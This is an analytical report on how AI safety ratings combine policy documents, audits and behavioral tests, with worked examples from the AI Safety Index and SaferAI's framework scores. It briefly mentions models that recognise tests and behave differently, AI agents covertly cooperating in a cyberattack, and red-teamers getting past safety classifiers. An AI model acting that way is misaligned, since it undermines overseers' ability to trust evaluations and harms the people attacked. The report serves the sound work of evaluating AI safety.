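# Combining Safety Documents and Behavioral Tests into One AI Readiness Score

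## Kinds of safety evidence and how they become one score

An AI readiness score is a single number, grade or rating meant to measure whether an AI system, or the company behind it, is ready for safe release. Non-profit groups, researchers and AI developers all publish such scores. The evidence behind them falls into four kinds. Documentary evidence shows that a policy, plan, commitment or disclosure exists and what it contains. Implementation evidence shows that a stated control is in place and that people carry it out. Behavioral evidence comes from tests of what the AI system does. Outcome evidence is the record of failures and harms once the system is in use.

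Two types of document matter for most of these scores. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes such frameworks as sets of gates, where the company tests a model for dangerous capabilities and the results determine whether work may continue and which protections must be in place first. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a particular model, describing its tests and safeguards. Because the card includes behavioral results, a mark given for publishing one records something quite different from a mark based on the results themselves.

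### From a document to a record of use

The weakest evidence for a company's claim that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon is a published document on the subject. A reader can conclude from the document's existence that someone at the company has thought about biological risk and was willing to publish on it, but not what the company will do. The document also gives critics a text to hold the company to.

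A definite commitment is better because outsiders know what would count as a breach. For example, the company might promise not to release a model above some capability threshold unless certain safeguards are running. Outsiders still don't know whether the company will keep that promise or change its wording. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote one such threshold in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's trigger for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic judged that its models may give such actors significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but a rater with a checklist item for "has a defined threshold"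 would give the same mark before and after it.

The next kind of evidence is that the safeguard is actually running. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report listed real-time classifiers, separate programs that check a conversation and block dangerous content, among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. But from May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's coverage of Anthropic's following Risk Report. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

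Anthropic later used a model to review everything those people had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most from the company's own teams or from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and concluded that other undiscovered gaps were now more likely. Implementation evidence can therefore show that a control runs on the systems someone checked, but not whether it would stop a determined person.

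That calls for a test, and two kinds are easily confused. One measures what the model can do without safeguards, and the other measures whether the safeguards hold against someone trying to get past them. In the September 2026 system card covering Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. The claim in the running example is therefore false for the model without safeguards and can only be true for the model with them, so a reader needs results from both tests. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its safeguards separates plan from performance by describing the protections in one part and covering red-teaming and automated evaluations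 of whether they work in another.

Even from a good test, a reassuring result is weaker evidence than a worrying one because, as Grey and Segerie point out, an evaluation can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. The tests in common use are also narrow. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent cover only known risks defined in advance, and 79 percent reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, which ignores how severe a failure would be. They add that a refusal rate is a proxy, and that halving a bad score need not halve the harm. A model may also recognize that it is probably being tested (evaluation awareness), which can make its behavior in the test a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

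How much a test is worth depends as well on who ran it and what they could see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out four assurance levels for outside audits:

- **Limited assurance.** Auditors have a few weeks, query several versions of the model from outside, and take the company's statements largely at face value. They can catch dangerous capabilities that standard methods bring out, and basic failures in safeguards. They cannot catch a gap between documentation and practice.
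- **Moderate assurance.** Over months, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, examine decision records, interview staff and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. This can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results in the areas they sample, though not sophisticated fraud.
- **High assurance.** Auditors stay for years, with full access to the models and authority to examine any process or decision. They can catch most concealment.
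- **Very high assurance.** Continuous verification, down to the hardware, lets auditors detect deliberate deception.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that the lowest audit level was the most rigorous in current practice and that the top two were not yet feasible. An audit at the lowest level would probably have missed Anthropic's contractor gap, because it would have examined the released product, not the feedback platforms.

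Outside testers do find things that developers miss. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that US and UK government testers found several ways around the company's classifiers, which it then repaired. But "externally reviewed" can also mean that someone outside the company examined a document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is a review of this second kind, on a subject other than biology. It is a good model of openness about access because METR, an independent evaluator, lists what it saw: five redacted passages, a draft internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

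The last kind of evidence is the record of how models are used after release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, with biological misuse among seven areas of harm. WDBO, a US radio station, carried a news report that unnamed actors had tried to use the models for research that could have led to biological weapons. A reader may conclude that people attempt this and that the company caught some of them. The number it missed is unknown, and nobody can work out a rate from these cases because Anthropic chose the most notable ones. Apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), none of the cases involved Claude Fable or the Mythos class, its most capable models. That might equally reflect better safeguards, restricted access to Mythos, or misuse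 that nobody detected. A clean record also can't rule out misuse in the 133 million exchanges that were not logged.

### What documents cover that a test cannot

Safety documents still matter alongside tests, because a test result applies to one model, in one configuration, on the day of the test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers keep retraining models and giving them new tools, and that businesses building on another company's model may get an update without notice. Each change can invalidate the earlier evidence, but the company's commitment about when it will test again and what it will do with a bad result carries over to the next model.

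Internal use is another gap. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a system somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it does not plan to release and has not put through the full set of pre-release tests. Outsiders can learn little about Model 2 from the public models' results, so they have to start from the company's policies to find out what limits apply internally. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine governance and security as well as models, because a model can cause harm even if it never reaches the public.

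Incident response is similar. In April 2026, after an outside tip that contractors had obtained a key to models beyond their assigned work, Anthropic contained the most serious part of the problem within 90 minutes. Questioning a model would not reveal whether its developer can do that. A written plan is some evidence that it can, a rehearsal would be better evidence, and its handling of an actual incident is better still.

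Safety documents are weak evidence about whether the current model is safe, but they are often the only evidence about future models. Documents and behavioral tests are meant to answer different questions, so a high score on one doesn't answer the other's question. This is the first problem with adding the scores together.

### How a score is built

Statisticians call a number of this kind a composite indicator, and they have long experience of building them for countries. The procedure in the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) has ten steps, but four do most of the work here. The builder rates each item, puts the ratings on one scale, gives each item a weight, and adds up the results. The usual formula is the weighted mean:

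S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, or S = Σ wᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the rating on item i, wᵢ is its weight, and the weights sum to 1.

If item i falls by one point, the score drops by that item's weight, wᵢ. To offset this, item j must rise by s points, where wⱼs = wᵢ, so s = wᵢ/wⱼ. The ratio of the weights is therefore the rate at which a gain in one item offsets a loss in another. If behavior has a weight of 0.4 and documents 0.2, two extra points for documents offset one lost point of behavior. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, derive this result and stress that the rate is constant, so a fall in behavior from 10 to 0 lowers the score by as much as a fall from 100 to 90.

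Compensation means that a high mark on one item makes up for a low mark on another. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) classes the weighted mean as fully compensatory. It contrasts this with rules that make low marks progressively harder to offset or prevent offsetting altogether, such as a veto, where one failed item blocks or caps the overall result.

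Munda and Nardo show that the weights in a weighted mean set an exchange rate between items, which depends on the items' scales, although most people who set weights think they are stating how important each item is. Suppose a safeguard blocks between 80 and 100 percent of dangerous requests across all the systems in a ranking. If the builder uses the percentage as it stands, one percentage point is worth one point. If the builder stretches the range so that 80 becomes 0 and 100 stays 100, one percentage point is worth five, and the same difference in blocking moves the combined score five times as much at the same stated weight. For this reason, *Ratings and rankings* (2011) advises builders not to equate nominal weights with importance and to publish statistics on each item's effective weight, which is how much the item actually moves the differences between scores.

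The OECD handbook treats all weights as value judgments, including equal ones. It warns that when items are weighted equally, a group with more items gets more weight, even if nobody decided that it should. For example, if a checklist has nine questions about documents and one about behavior, all weighted equally, the document questions make up 90 percent of the score.

### Two systems that score 75

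Here are two invented systems, rated from 0 to 100 on four items of equal weight.

| Item | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 90 | 60 |
| Policy commitments | 90 | 70 |
| Controls in place | 80 | 80 |
| Behavior under test | 40 | 90 |
| **Mean** | **75** | **75** |

Suppose the behavior rating is the percentage of requests for weapons help that the system refused, with one try per request. System A then has an attack success rate (the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed) of 60 percent, and System B has one of 10 percent. Someone deciding which to release would hardly call them equal. Yet if System A's developer improves its documents enough to raise their rating from 90 to 100 and changes nothing else, System A's combined score passes System B's, 77.5 to 75.

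The tie also depends on the weights. If the other items split the remaining weight equally, A scores higher when behavior counts for less than a quarter of the total, and B scores higher when it counts for more. At a weight of 0.4 for behavior, A scores 68 and B scores 78. The higher weight is an improvement, but A's developer can still offset poor behavior with better documentation, although each lost point then takes a larger gain in documentation to recover.

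A reader cannot tell from the 75 alone which item failed, or whether any did. With four equal weights, a system with perfect marks on three items and zero on behavior also gets 75, so a score of 75 or lower cannot rule out total failure in behavioral testing. The OECD handbook lists this as a drawback of composite scores, which "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions" when their construction is not transparent.

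The reader also can't tell how strong the evidence was. System B's 90 for behavior counts the same whether it came from a moderate-assurance audit lasting months or from an afternoon's work by the developer's own staff.

Missing evidence is a bigger problem because it can raise a score. If System A's developer never publishes the behavioral result and the rater averages the remaining three items, A gets 87 instead of 75. If the rater enters a zero for the missing test, A gets 65. Both conventions are defensible, but their scores differ by 22 points.

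Safety evidence can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, and they want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. A recently run test can also rely on old questions. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the biology judgment for Claude Mythos 5.1, observed that the newest automated test for the CB-2 threshold had first appeared in May 2026, with an earlier model. The developer may have rerun the test the week before release, but its questions were still chosen for the earlier model.

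## The AI Safety Index: six domain grades averaged into one

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes letter grades for the safety practices of leading AI companies about twice a year. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026 and grades Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and three Chinese companies: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The overall grade is the equally weighted mean of six domain grades, so strong grades in some domains can offset weak ones in others. In this edition, that put Meta ahead of two companies that did better on demonstrated harms.

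### From 37 indicators to one letter

The Institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Their sources are system cards, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered. The evidence goes into one grading sheet per domain, with an entry for each company under each indicator. At this stage the entries contain facts but no marks.

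Seven outside reviewers then read the sheets. Most are academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager of Oxford. They give each company a letter grade in each domain, using written descriptions of each grade. In the Current Harms domain, for example, a C means occasional moderate failures and reasonable robustness, while an F means widespread failures and uncontrolled serious harms. Not every reviewer grades every domain. The Institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so each reviewer decides how much weight to give a benchmark result compared with, say, a lawsuit.

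The letters become numbers on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F nothing, with pluses and minuses in between. The Institute averages the reviewers' numbers in each domain and then averages the six domains:

Overall = (Risk Assessment + Current Harms + Safety Frameworks + Existential Safety + Governance + Information Sharing) / 6

A company with a B in five domains and an F for Current Harms would average 2.5, which is a C+, the highest overall grade any company got.

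Reviewers decide how to weight the indicators within each domain, so the exact weight of a test result is unknown. If the nine indicators in Current Harms counted equally, its four benchmark suites would make up roughly 4/9 of 1/6, or 7.4 percent, of the overall grade. The Information Sharing domain makes up 16.7 percent. Its ten indicators include whether the company answered the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for the time being.

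Outsiders can't reproduce the scores exactly either. The Institute publishes overall scores to two decimals but domain grades only as letters, and it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Averaging Meta's six letters gives 1.05, against a published 1.32, and the same calculation comes out too low for every company. This is probably because the Institute rounds down when it assigns letters. Anthropic's 2.66 appears as a C+, although it is much closer to the 2.7 of a B-. (OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the scorecard, which fits rounding down, but as a C+ in the results chapter.) If the domain letters follow the same rule, most domain scores could be up to about 0.4 points higher than their letters indicate, and an F could be almost 0.7 higher, because a D- starts at 0.7. The recalculations below use the letters, so they are approximate.

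### What the domains measure

The Future of Life Institute describes two of the six domains in terms of practice. Current Harms covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes", and Risk Assessment covers "implemented assessments, not stated commitments".

Three domains, which make up half of the overall grade, rest mainly on company policies and disclosures. Safety Frameworks is based on the companies' published frameworks, graded using indicators from the nonprofit SaferAI. Governance and Accountability covers legal structure and whistleblowing policy, though it also covers how the company has treated actual whistleblowers. Information Sharing covers what a company publishes, which voluntary codes it has signed, and how it engages with proposed regulation. The remaining domain, Existential Safety, combines written strategy, monitoring of models in internal use,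 and safety research.

Risk Assessment is implementation evidence in the sense used here, because a company gets credit for testing its model whatever the tests find. After testing its flagship model, Muse Spark, Meta placed it in the company's own "high risk" band for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and at "moderate or lower" with them. A reviewer could reasonably reward Meta for running the tests and publishing the results. But the grading scale also takes the results into account. An A requires both state-of-the-art evaluations and "no serious harm potential", so no single letter fits a company that tests thoroughly and finds something alarming.

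The Current Harms domain combines four benchmark suites with indicators for watermarking, user privacy, major safety incidents, military use, and whether safeguards are protected from removal by fine-tuning (further training), so it isn't purely behavioral, despite its description. These indicators can outweigh the tests. xAI matches Google DeepMind's average on three of the suites and does better on the fourth, yet xAI gets an F and Google DeepMind a C. Judging by the reviewers' comments, the reason is that xAI's chatbot produced sexualized images, including some of minors.

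### How Meta finishes ahead

Here is the full scorecard.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
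| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, with a D+ to their D-, but below them on Current Harms, where it gets a D- and they each get a C-.

Meta trails Z.ai by 1.0 grade points on Current Harms but leads it by a total of 3.9 across the other domains: 1.3 on Risk Assessment, 1.3 on Governance, 1.0 on Safety Frameworks and 0.3 on Information Sharing. Meta also trails Alibaba Cloud by 1.0 on Current Harms, but its lead across the other domains is 3.2 because Alibaba Cloud does slightly better than Z.ai on Governance.

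Some of Meta's lead reflects testing it did before releasing Muse Spark. It ran dangerous-capability tests on the model and brought in outside firms, including Apollo Research and SecureBio. Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned no external testing of this kind. But Meta averages 1.0 on the two practice domains, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud average 0.85 each, a gap too small to mean much with letter grades this coarse. Most of Meta's lead comes from the three domains about policies and disclosure, where it averages 1.43, compared with 0.57 for Z.ai and 0.80 for Alibaba Cloud.

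The reviewers considered more than whether Meta had documents. They praised its safety framework for "strong threat modeling" but complained that it leaves thresholds undisclosed and gives the board no power over deployment. On whistleblowing, they marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, although the policy itself was reasonable. Unlike a checklist, human graders can give a document less credit when it is weak or when the company acts badly despite it. Even so, Meta's flawed framework earned it a whole grade point more than Z.ai, which has published none.

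At least one credit to Meta is doubtful. The Institute's highlights include bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) that "cover catastrophic risk factors". But the grading sheet describes Meta's AI bounty program as limited to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data, and not updated since Muse Spark's release.

### Capping the grade at Current Harms

If no company's overall grade could be higher than its Current Harms grade, Meta would fall from D+ to D-, level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and the other eight companies' grades would stay the same. Meta might also fall behind those two in points. They have 0.88 and 0.87, while a D- could mean anything from 0.7 to just under 1.0, and the decimal score behind Meta's D- is unpublished.

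Reweighting is a clumsier way to get a similar result. Current Harms now counts for 17 percent of the grade. If the other five domains split the remaining weight equally, it would have to count for about 39 percent for Alibaba Cloud to pass Meta, and about 44 percent for Z.ai to do so.

The D- is in the domain that is supposed to show how models behave, but the grading sheet lists Meta's model, Muse Spark, as "Not available" for all four benchmark suites. The cap is therefore a less clear demonstration of compensation than it first appears.

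The reviewers' comments focus on children's safety instead. In a case brought by New Mexico's attorney general, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. Court filings in the case alleged that Meta had let minors use AI companians for romantic and sexual purposes despite warnings from its own staff. Meta said the filings relied on selected documents to give an inaccurate picture. It had also asked the court to keep AI chatbots out of the trial. Because the verdict concerns Meta's platforms, it is unclear how much it should count against the company's AI.

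Meta's D- therefore rests mostly on outcome evidence, some of which may have little to do with Muse Spark. The reversal does occur in the arithmetic, since averaging hides a poor record of harm in a better overall grade. But the Index has no benchmark results for Meta, so this isn't a case of good paperwork hiding a failed test. It is also unclear whether the reviewers ignored the missing scores or held them against the company, and a D- is compatible with both.

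The result also depends on which domains can cap the grade. If Risk Assessment could cap it as well, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would drop to F and Meta would be ahead again with its D-. That order has some justification, because Meta looked for dangerous capabilities and reported some, while the sheets contain no comparable tests from the other two.

### Z.ai's test results beside its policies

Z.ai has benchmark results, so its sheets in Appendix A of the Index allow the comparison that Meta's do not. The table lists these results beside some of Z.ai's other entries.

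| Item | Domain | Entry for Z.ai | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (Stanford) | Current Harms | 0.81 out of 1 | Behavioral |
| AIR-Bench (Stanford) | Current Harms | 0.94 out of 1 | Behavioral |
| TrustLLM | Current Harms | 0.58 out of 1 | Behavioral |
| Center for AI Safety suite | Current Harms | 54.5, where lower is better | Behavioral |
| Safeguards against fine-tuning | Current Harms | Full model released, no tamper-resistant safeguards | Implementation |
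| Watermarking | Current Harms | "Yes", citing a Chinese national standard | Documentary |
| User privacy | Current Harms | Trains on users' inputs by default | Documentary |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Risk Assessment | No details of any evaluation | Missing |
| External testing before release | Risk Assessment | None commissioned | Implementation |
| Safety framework | Safety Frameworks | None; signed a shared set of commitments | Documentary |

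AIR-Bench sends a model 5,694 requests that break rules drawn from regulations and company policies, and counts how many it refuses. Z.ai scored highest among the eight companies with scores, even though its grade is a D-. It scored 0.94, compared with 0.93 for OpenAI and 0.86 for Anthropic.

The same reader would also miss a serious failure. The Center for AI Safety suite includes expert-level virology questions that specialists judged hazardous enough to refuse. Z.ai scores 98.4 on them. Lower is better throughout the suite, so this must be the percentage of questions that the model failed to refuse. Alibaba Cloud and Google DeepMind score 99.5, and Anthropic has the best result, at 42.3. Z.ai does much better on some other tests in the suite, such as one that measures whether a model lies under pressure, and these bring its average down to 54.5.

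The virology result is one of six in its suite, the suite is one of nine indicators in the Current Harms domain, and that domain is one of six. With equal weights at every level, the result would make up 1/324 of the overall grade, or about 0.3 percent. A reviewer who thought it decisive could give it far more weight within Current Harms, but the domain would still count for only a sixth of the overall grade.

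Missing results can also raise a model's average in these suites. Alibaba Cloud has no score on the test of how well AI agents resist attack, and its suite average of 56.3 is the mean of the other five tests. Five of the seven models that took the missing test scored below 56 on it, so a score there would probably have lowered Alibaba Cloud's average. Similarly, Google DeepMind's model scored 0.00 on HELM Safety's test of social bias, but its listed average of 0.87 matches the mean of the other four tests. Counting the zero would lower that average to 0.70, just above Mistral's 0.67, which is the lowest. Leaving out the zero may well be right, because the test accepts only exact matches and a score of exactly zero looks more like a formatting failure than total bias. But the sheet has no note about the omission.

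Some entries in Current Harms aren't based on observation. The watermarking indicator is meant to cover real-world implementation, but the "Yes" for the three Chinese companies is based on a standard that requires them to label AI content and on the government's efforts to enforce it. The sheet includes no check of whether their labels work.

Z.ai's release of its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) also makes its good refusal scores harder to interpret. The benchmarks tested the model with its safety training intact, but anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove that training. Within the same domain, open weights count as a weakness under the fine-tuning indicator and as a strength under user privacy, where the Institute looks for models that people can run on their own machines.

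The sheets don't always describe the same model, either. Z.ai's benchmark results are for GLM 5.1, while its risk-assessment entries are for GLM 5. For xAI, the evidence covers three different versions of Grok. This matters less for a company grade than it would for a model grade, but it is another reason not to read the letter as a judgment of the product now on sale. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warns business readers that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production.

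### What the Institute admits, and what it found

The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information, which the companies control. It says it cannot independently verify their claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. This matters most for Risk Assessment, where "implemented" usually means that the company's own system card describes a test. The sheet has an indicator for independent experts who check a developer's evaluations, but it lists "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies.

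The Institute also admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company that tests its models but publishes nothing could get the same F as one that doesn't test. The index omits some important practices, such as spending on protecting model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose them.

The Institute wants readers to treat the benchmarks as a minimum standard, not a full picture of harm. The benchmarks don't cover wrongful deaths, self-harm or effects on education, and the Institute's reviewers observed that serious harms occur in deployed products even when scores are strong.

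One of the Institute's main findings is that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It reached this conclusion after comparing leaders' reassuring statements with commercial conduct and lobbying at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached danger thresholds. Yet a sixth of every company's grade is for its published safety framework, and much of another third is for policies and disclosure. The reviewers marked down promises they distrusted, but averaging gives a point for a framework the same weight as a point for fewer harms.

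This scoring gives companies an incentive to publish safety documents. On its website, the Future of Life Institute lists ways for companies to raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort". For Z.ai, the advice includes publishing a safety framework and a whistleblower policy. If a new framework earned Z.ai the same C- as Meta's, its overall score would rise from 0.88 to about 1.05, and its grade from D- to D, with no change to any model. Some of the advice isn't about documents, such as the suggestion that Mistral improve its weak benchmark results.

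The Index uses evidence up to June 3, 2026. Its grades for Anthropic and OpenAI are based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but by the time the Index came out, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 Sol. The grades also predate the July cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covers that attack.

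### Four editions of public grades

In the first edition, in November 2024, seven reviewers graded six companies across six domains. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and the other five got D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Meta has improved the most since then, rising from last place to fourth. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, it rose from D to D+, while OpenAI fell from C+ to C and both xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F.

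The Institute keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow such changes. The 2026 edition kept all 35 indicators from the previous one and added two to Current Harms, for major safety incidents and military use. The additions make that domain a better record of real harm, but benchmark suites are now four of its nine indicators, down from four of seven. A change in a company's Current Harms grade between the two editions may therefore reflect the new indicators as well as the company's behavior.

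The Institute says it publishes grades because companies' commitments and claims are scattered across many documents, and specialists and the public need a way to compare them. It also argues that the gap between companies' capabilities and their safety pledges calls for outside scrutiny. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, said of the first edition that its purpose was "not to shame anybody". In 2026 he told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and noted that more than half of them now take part (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). That account of the survey's effect comes from the grader itself. Participation has gone down as well as up, with xAI failing to return the survey for the first time since the first edition.

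Axios also noted that the Institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share those concerns. The Institute says it chose them because they had expertise and no conflicts of interest. A panel with different views might well give different grades, particularly for Existential Safety, where no company got above a D+.

Companies have said little in response to the index. After the December 2025 edition, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). xAI sent what appeared to be an automated message, "Legacy media lies", and the other six companies did not immediately respond.

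Mistral raised a more substantial objection to the 2026 grades, telling Axios that the approach penalizes companies that release open-weight models, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It added that a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The objection is partly valid for the fine-tuning indicator, and a test of the bare model misses any controls that a customer adds later. But it can't explain much of Mistral's F for Current Harms. Mistral's model had the worst average on all four benchmark suites, including a refusal score of 0.40 on AIR-Bench, where no other company scored below 0.77. Z.ai and DeepSeek also release the full weights of their leading models, and they got a C- and a D-.

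## SaferAI's ratings of published frameworks, and xAI's record

SaferAI, the nonprofit whose indicators the AI Safety Index uses to grade safety frameworks, also rates those frameworks itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies using only what each document commits the company to do, so no test result or incident can change the score. The record of xAI, which develops the Grok models, offers a way to check how informative such a score is. The company set a numeric limit on lying in its framework and then published test results that anyone can compare with that limit.

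### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI adapted its 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score. Risk identification covers how a company finds threats and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and the measurable thresholds that follow from that. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and how the company will check that they work. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and what outsiders get to see.

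For each criterion, the raters pick one of seven marks, from 0 percent for a subject the framework never mentions to 100 percent. Firm wording such as "we will" earns a higher mark than hedged wording such as "we may consider". SaferAI publishes its reasoning and the supporting quotations for all 780 marks, so its score is much easier to dispute than a letter grade from a panel whose individual marks are confidential.

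A framework gets 75 percent on a criterion when "implementation appears thorough", and 90 percent when implementation appears "complete, robust, and mature". Nobody can observe implementation by reading a framework, so in practice frameworks earn these marks through detailed description.

Here are the scores, in percent. The last column is not part of SaferAI's method and simply repeats each company's lowest dimension.

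| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 28 |
| G42 | 24 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 17 |
| Meta | 21 | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 12 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 7 |
| Amazon | 18 | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 11 |
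| xAI | 16 | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 5 |
| NVIDIA | 16 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 11 |
| Magic | 11 | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Naver | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 7 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The median overall score is 18 percent. A company that copied the best provision among its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, so nearly half of the scale covers commitments that no company in the study makes in full. SaferAI deliberately set the standard high, and accepts that low scores partly reflect how young the field is. These figures come from the 2026 revision of the study, but Anthropic's top score is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

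The choice of companies affects the results too. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that ranks third. It also leaves out companies that have no framework instead of giving them zero. Stelling and colleagues name six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), that promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks but have not. Giving these six a zero would lower the median from 18 percent to 13.5 percent.

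### Why SaferAI dropped system cards

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents, including system cards and research papers. The current study covers only frameworks, for three reasons. First, a framework is a standing commitment, while a system card or paper may describe something the company did once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the raters could not tell whether it still does this. Second, some companies publish much more than others, so rating all their documents could favor the larger ones. Third, system cards vary so much in depth, even from the same developer, that SaferAI found them hard to score consistently.

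These are good reasons if the aim is to measure commitments, and the score is cleaner than one that mixes promises with test results. But SaferAI now ignores the documents in which a company is most likely to reveal that it broke a promise.

Stelling and colleagues state two limits of the score. First, a company's practice may be better or worse than its framework, so the score may underrate careful companies that write little and overrate companies that write well but don't follow through. Second, a framework can meet the criteria by describing a process, whether or not the process is any good. For example, a company could earn marks for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch anything.

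### How xAI gets 16 percent

xAI's overall score is the mean of 22, 21, 5 and 16. It ties for fourth place on risk identification and for third on risk analysis, but comes last on risk treatment. Averaging puts it joint eighth with NVIDIA, which scored almost three times as high on treatment. If each company's lowest dimension set its overall score, xAI would be joint last with Cohere, and OpenAI would overtake Anthropic.

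So compensation occurs even in a score made entirely from documents. xAI's framework does well on describing dangers. Its mark for modeling how risks lead to harm, 31 percent, is second only to Meta's 41, and it sets out the stages of making a biological weapon and the steps at which xAI's models should refuse to help. But it is the weakest of the 12 frameworks on treatment, which covers what the company will do about the dangers. Raising its treatment score to the median of 21 would add only four points to its total.

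In SaferAI's 2024 ratings, xAI got 0 out of 5, the lowest score of six companies, according to the news report *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. xAI had not published a framework at the time. Its later score uses a different scale and different evidence, so the rise from 0 doesn't measure how much xAI's practice improved.

### From eleven example thresholds to none

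xAI's February 2025 draft framework contained eleven example thresholds. Six were for tests of dangerous knowledge and hacking skill, one was for lying, and four were for tests of a model's values, such as whether it seeks power. All were placeholders, written in the form "X% (e.g. 15%)", and xAI said it would set real ones later. It planned to publish an updated version within three months.

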